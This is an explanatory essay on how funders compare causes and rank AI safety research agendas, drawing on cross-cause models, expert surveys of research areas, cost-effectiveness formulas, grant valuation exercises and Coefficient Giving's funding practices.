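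Even consistent rankings may not be enough if they give only the order. The two hen campaigns from earlier improve 40 and 10 years of hens' lives per dollar, and the human program does 5 units of good. With a moral weight of 0.1 for hens, the campaigns score 4 and 1, and the human program beats both. With a weight of 0.2, they score 8 and 2, and the human program falls between them. The stronger campaign and the human program each beat the weaker campaign at both weights, so a donor who knows only those two results can't tell whether the stronger campaign or the human program is better.

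Estimating how much better one option is than another solves this problem. If the human program is 2.5 times as good as the weaker campaign, and the stronger campaign is 4 times as good as the weaker one, then the stronger campaign is 1.6 times as good as the human program. One comparison between a hen campaign and a human program can link a whole list of hen campaigns to a whole list of human programs. But that comparison requires a moral weight for hens, and an error in the weight affects every comparison between the two lists.

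### What a joint ranking requires

The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities opened in May 2026, makes these connections between whole giving funds. Its *Methodology* explains that the staff first simulate each fund's results thousands or millions of times, in units that suit the fund's work, such as years of chicken suffering averted. They then convert these units into a common one, based on a year of human life lived with disability, using different rates for each worldview.

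Each worldview also has to include an attitude to risk. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that chickens can suffer as much as humans and a 50% chance that they can't suffer at all. Someone else might be certain that chickens can suffer half as much as humans. Helping chickens has the same expected value for both people, but only the first thinks it might achieve nothing, and a risk-averse worldview would give the fund a lower score because of that possibility.

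The weight given to effects at different times matters even more. Each worldview has a separate weight for each of six periods, the last of which begins 500 years from now. Giving that period any substantial weight produces enormous scores for funds that try to prevent human extinction. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total probability, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

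The staff then have to reconcile the worldviews to divide one budget, and philosophers have no settled method for this. The staff use six methods and average the results, giving more weight to the methods they trust more. The model allocates $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering each fund's estimated cost-effectiveness as that fund receives more. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was more than $700,000, which the staff divided according to the recommended split.

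Some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. When a commenter questioned giving 46% of the money to animal welfare while AI is advancing so quickly, Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that the model already cuts the estimated effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%. Davis chose that figure after informally asking several people, but said that raising the cut to 90% would not move much more money to AI. The staff have less confidence in how they divide money among the catastrophic-risk funds, because the split depends on how much of the extinction risk comes from AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The standards of evidence are also uneven, as Moss described. Some funds' estimates include more self-criticism than others', so the staff use their judgment to avoid penalizing the cautious ones.

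Another commenter worried that researchers whose backgrounds leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks were making so many of the judgment calls. Davis disputed that description of the team but agreed that no organization in the movement is unbiased. He wished other groups would build similar models so that people could compare the results. Such a group could start from the estimates that within-cause researchers already produce. Based on the 2025 figures, it would need only three or four people to match Rethink Priorities' cross-cause staff.

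## How AI safety research agendas are ranked

AI safety research aims to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Its funders have to rely on judgment when they rank research agendas, which are lines of research with a shared aim and method, because they can't measure how much harm each one prevents. GiveWell can check its estimates against child deaths after a bednet campaign, but most of the harm that AI safety funders worry about hasn't happened, and if it never does, nobody will know for certain which projects prevented it. Funders can count papers, citations or newly trained researchers, but a paper can collect hundreds of citations without making anyone safer.

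Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) maps the field, with about 800 links. For many agendas, it lists the reasons the work might help, the standard criticisms, the funders and a rough number of staff. The compilers estimate, for example, that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work on "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A funder could use such figures to judge how neglected an agenda is, but the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and do not rank the agendas. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, ranks risks by severity but does not cover how feasible it is to reduce them.

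### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, set out to rank the research itself. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of relevant papers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose from 20 categories, containing 105 areas of technical research, and rated only the areas they knew. For each area, they said on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether they accepted two statements:

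- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. These are the top six areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

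| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
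| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order at the top depends on very few people. Three respondents rated the importance of the first area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. The second area would have come fifth if one of the three people who rated its tractability had scored it a point lower. The sixth area had 16 raters, so the same change would lower its score by only about 0.3.

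The broader pattern is more believable. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and raters agreed most closely about areas of this kind. Theoretical questions about why neural networks learn so well came last, although only three people rated each of the three lowest-ranked areas.

O'Brien and colleagues say that every area in their top 15 averages at least 4 on both questions, but two fall short on tractability. Safety in interactions between AI agents averages 3.86, and understanding how language models reason averages 3.5. Two lower-ranked areas do meet the cutoff, one on transparency and communication protocols and the other on building AI that accommodates several value systems. Applying the rule as stated would replace the first two areas with these, and the list would still have 15.

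Another 29 areas have no score because too few people rated them. They include everything on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Specialists may also overrate their own fields, which O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because responses were anonymous. Different people rated different areas, so a 4 in one area may not mean the same as a 4 in another.

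The scale hides large differences. A respondent could strongly agree that solving either of two problems would significantly reduce the risk, even if solving one would reduce it a hundred times as much as solving the other. The best area's score is less than five times the worst's, a far narrower spread than Ord found among health interventions. An area with a score of 20 is not necessarily twice as good a use of money as one with a score of 10.

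O'Brien and colleagues also list areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Checking the hardware and software that AI developers rely on | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
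| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Encrypting weights and managing the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing, which keeps weights secret while a model runs | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampered models or training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 |

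Six of the nine concern security. An average near 3 means respondents were neutral or divided about what $10 million would achieve, and they may have expected more from $100 million. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, two-to-five-year programs for security work.

They did not score neglectedness, the remaining factor in the ITN framework. The tractability question partly covers it in principle, because it asks what additional money would achieve. But respondents received no figures on current spending, so some may have considered only how hard the problem was.

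### Counting the work already under way

A newer ranking does include existing work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, compared 68 projects for protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use AI. Fourteen workshop participants rated each project's importance, seven other experts rated the effort it would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The formula was:

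Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The formula assumes that if three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth would contribute a quarter of the value. This is crude, since the fourth group might duplicate the others' work or be the only one to succeed, but it lowers the scores of crowded projects.

Ranking by cost-effectiveness gives a very different order from ranking by importance. Confidential computing came fourth on importance, with 42.73 points, but scored only 0.02 on cost-effectiveness. A public hub of security guides and tools came first on cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, with just 8.75 points for importance. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that many of the most important projects are also among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien's respondents had reached a similar view of confidential computing.

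The hub's first place is even less secure than that of the top area in the earlier survey. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. This lets raters express large differences but gives one enthusiastic rater a lot of influence. The hub's average and reported spread are possible only if 12 people rated it and exactly one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

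Some of the authors also have a financial interest in the results. Irregular, a security company whose staff helped design the process, sells security tests and audits of AI systems. Protocols for such audits came second on cost-effectiveness, and specifications for security testing came third. Gekker and colleagues disclose the conflict, and the research organization RAND had independent reviewers check for signs that it influenced the recommendations.

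### Putting values on grants

Researchers can look back at what particular grants achieved instead of rating whole areas. Nuño Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) describes an early attempt, in which six researchers estimated the relative value of the larger grants using two methods. In one, they compared pairs of grants in an app. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. They gave their answers as ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value.

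In many cases, the ranges that one person gave for the same grant by two different methods did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the researchers' final ranges mostly overlapped with one another's, but some were so wide that overlap was almost guaranteed. For one grant, a researcher gave a range of 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, since the participants may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure.

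Many participants attributed most of the total value to one grant, much as a few interventions account for most of the benefit in global health. Before the discussion, one researcher attributed 71% of the total value to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. Several other grants seemed close to worthless to most participants.

The exercise took roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere considers the method suitable for quick evaluations, but for more important decisions recommends estimating each step by which a project might help. For the Oxford group, Sempere assumed a 12% chance that someone would build AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, this would happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the builder. Sempere also assumed that the group's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

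Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in existential risk of about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's published result is half that, and a second version, which used ranges instead of single numbers, came to 0.52. The most important guess is the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mostly on the senior job at DeepMind held by Allan Dafoe, the group's former leader. Sempere thought a better estimate might be less than half a point or more than five. The calculation is no more certain than the researchers' direct estimates, but critics can see which number to dispute.

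Scott Alexander (2024), in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, asked blog readers with experience in the field to value researchers, journalists, think tanks and other goods against one another. Among 50 usable answers, the median respondent valued one additional technical researcher as much as giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker. The answers varied widely, and Alexander suggests using them only as a very rough starting point. One commenter objected that respondents had badly undervalued policy by equating a five-point improvement in American AI policy with no more than about $8.1 million for a grantmaker. Others replied that the "five points" were too poorly defined to judge whether this was too low.

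### How the largest funder chooses

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has to compare research agendas when deciding what to fund. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organizations into the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

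Coefficient Giving's staff turn down some good AI proposals to concentrate on their most important priorities. The funding bar for global health is 1,000x, but Coefficient Giving gives no figure for AI safety and refers instead to grants "clearly above our bar." A figure would be hard to interpret anyway without an agreed measure of how much good a grant does.

The staff also use the ITN framework within this cause. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship on the funder's technical team, lists among the fellows' tasks writing up the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. Fellows may interview outside experts for these write-ups, which help the team decide which projects to create as well as which to accept.

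Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for gaps in the field and then for people to fill them, instead of waiting for applications. It closed an open call for proposals on AI governance partly to free staff for this work, and later launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of new organizations. It has committed $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organization for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

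Starting an organization takes far more staff time per dollar than approving an application. The change therefore makes sense only if the new organizations are much better than what applicants propose, or if nobody suitable is applying to do the work. Staff give the second reason, and say that dozens of needed projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, don't exist yet.

Rankings also depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. A research program that needs ten years may be the best choice if powerful AI is twenty years away, but useless if it is three years away. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a separate team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to do if AI transforms the world within the next few years. The other teams specialize by subject and support work suited to a range of arrival dates.

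### Why good organizations still lack money

In 2026, a manager at Coefficient Giving wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. Alexander found this puzzling and named five organizations that could absorb another $10 million, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models. Alexander also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of investigation, and argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same unless the approach doesn't work, in which case the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop using it.

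The manager gave several reasons why a good organization might still need money:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving and is looking for other donors.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the bar.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every organization every few months.
- It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

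The first two reasons are compatible with a well-run funder. The last two suggest that some grants above the bar have not yet received attention, as Alexander suspected. The manager added that new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and finding founders, which take more time and context than reviewing applications.

Coefficient Giving has since described several ways of moving faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety. Some critics want funders to score applications against published criteria, as many traditional foundations do, so that outsiders can see why one project was funded over another. The scores would still depend on judgment, but people could check whether the grants matched the funder's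 stated priorities.

### When the budget changes the ranking

A ranking based on spending $10 million may no longer suit a funder that commits over $1 billion a year. Suppose project A does 10 units of good with its first $10 million and can't use any more, while project B does nothing until it has $50 million and then does 100. A funder should choose A if it has $10 million but B if it has $50 million. Some of the security work that O'Brien's respondents considered intractable may similarly need a large budget before it does any good.

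Areas near the top of the survey may also have less need for another $10 million than they did in early 2025. O'Brien and colleagues name the AI trends research group Epoch AI as an example of a funded organization working on their top-ranked area. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch in 2026 with $68 million over three years, and is also giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, whose work on controlling untrustworthy AI overlaps with the fourth-ranked area. The survey's ratings came before these grants, though more money may still do a lot of good in both areas.

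Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, now limits what it can achieve, which could change the ranking again. Suppose a $1 million grant does 3 units of good per dollar and takes 100 hours to investigate, while a $50 million grant does 2 units per dollar and takes 200 hours. The smaller grant does more good per dollar, but the larger one does 500,000 units per hour of staff time, compared with 30,000. If the money would otherwise sit unspent, the grantmaker should investigate the larger grant first.
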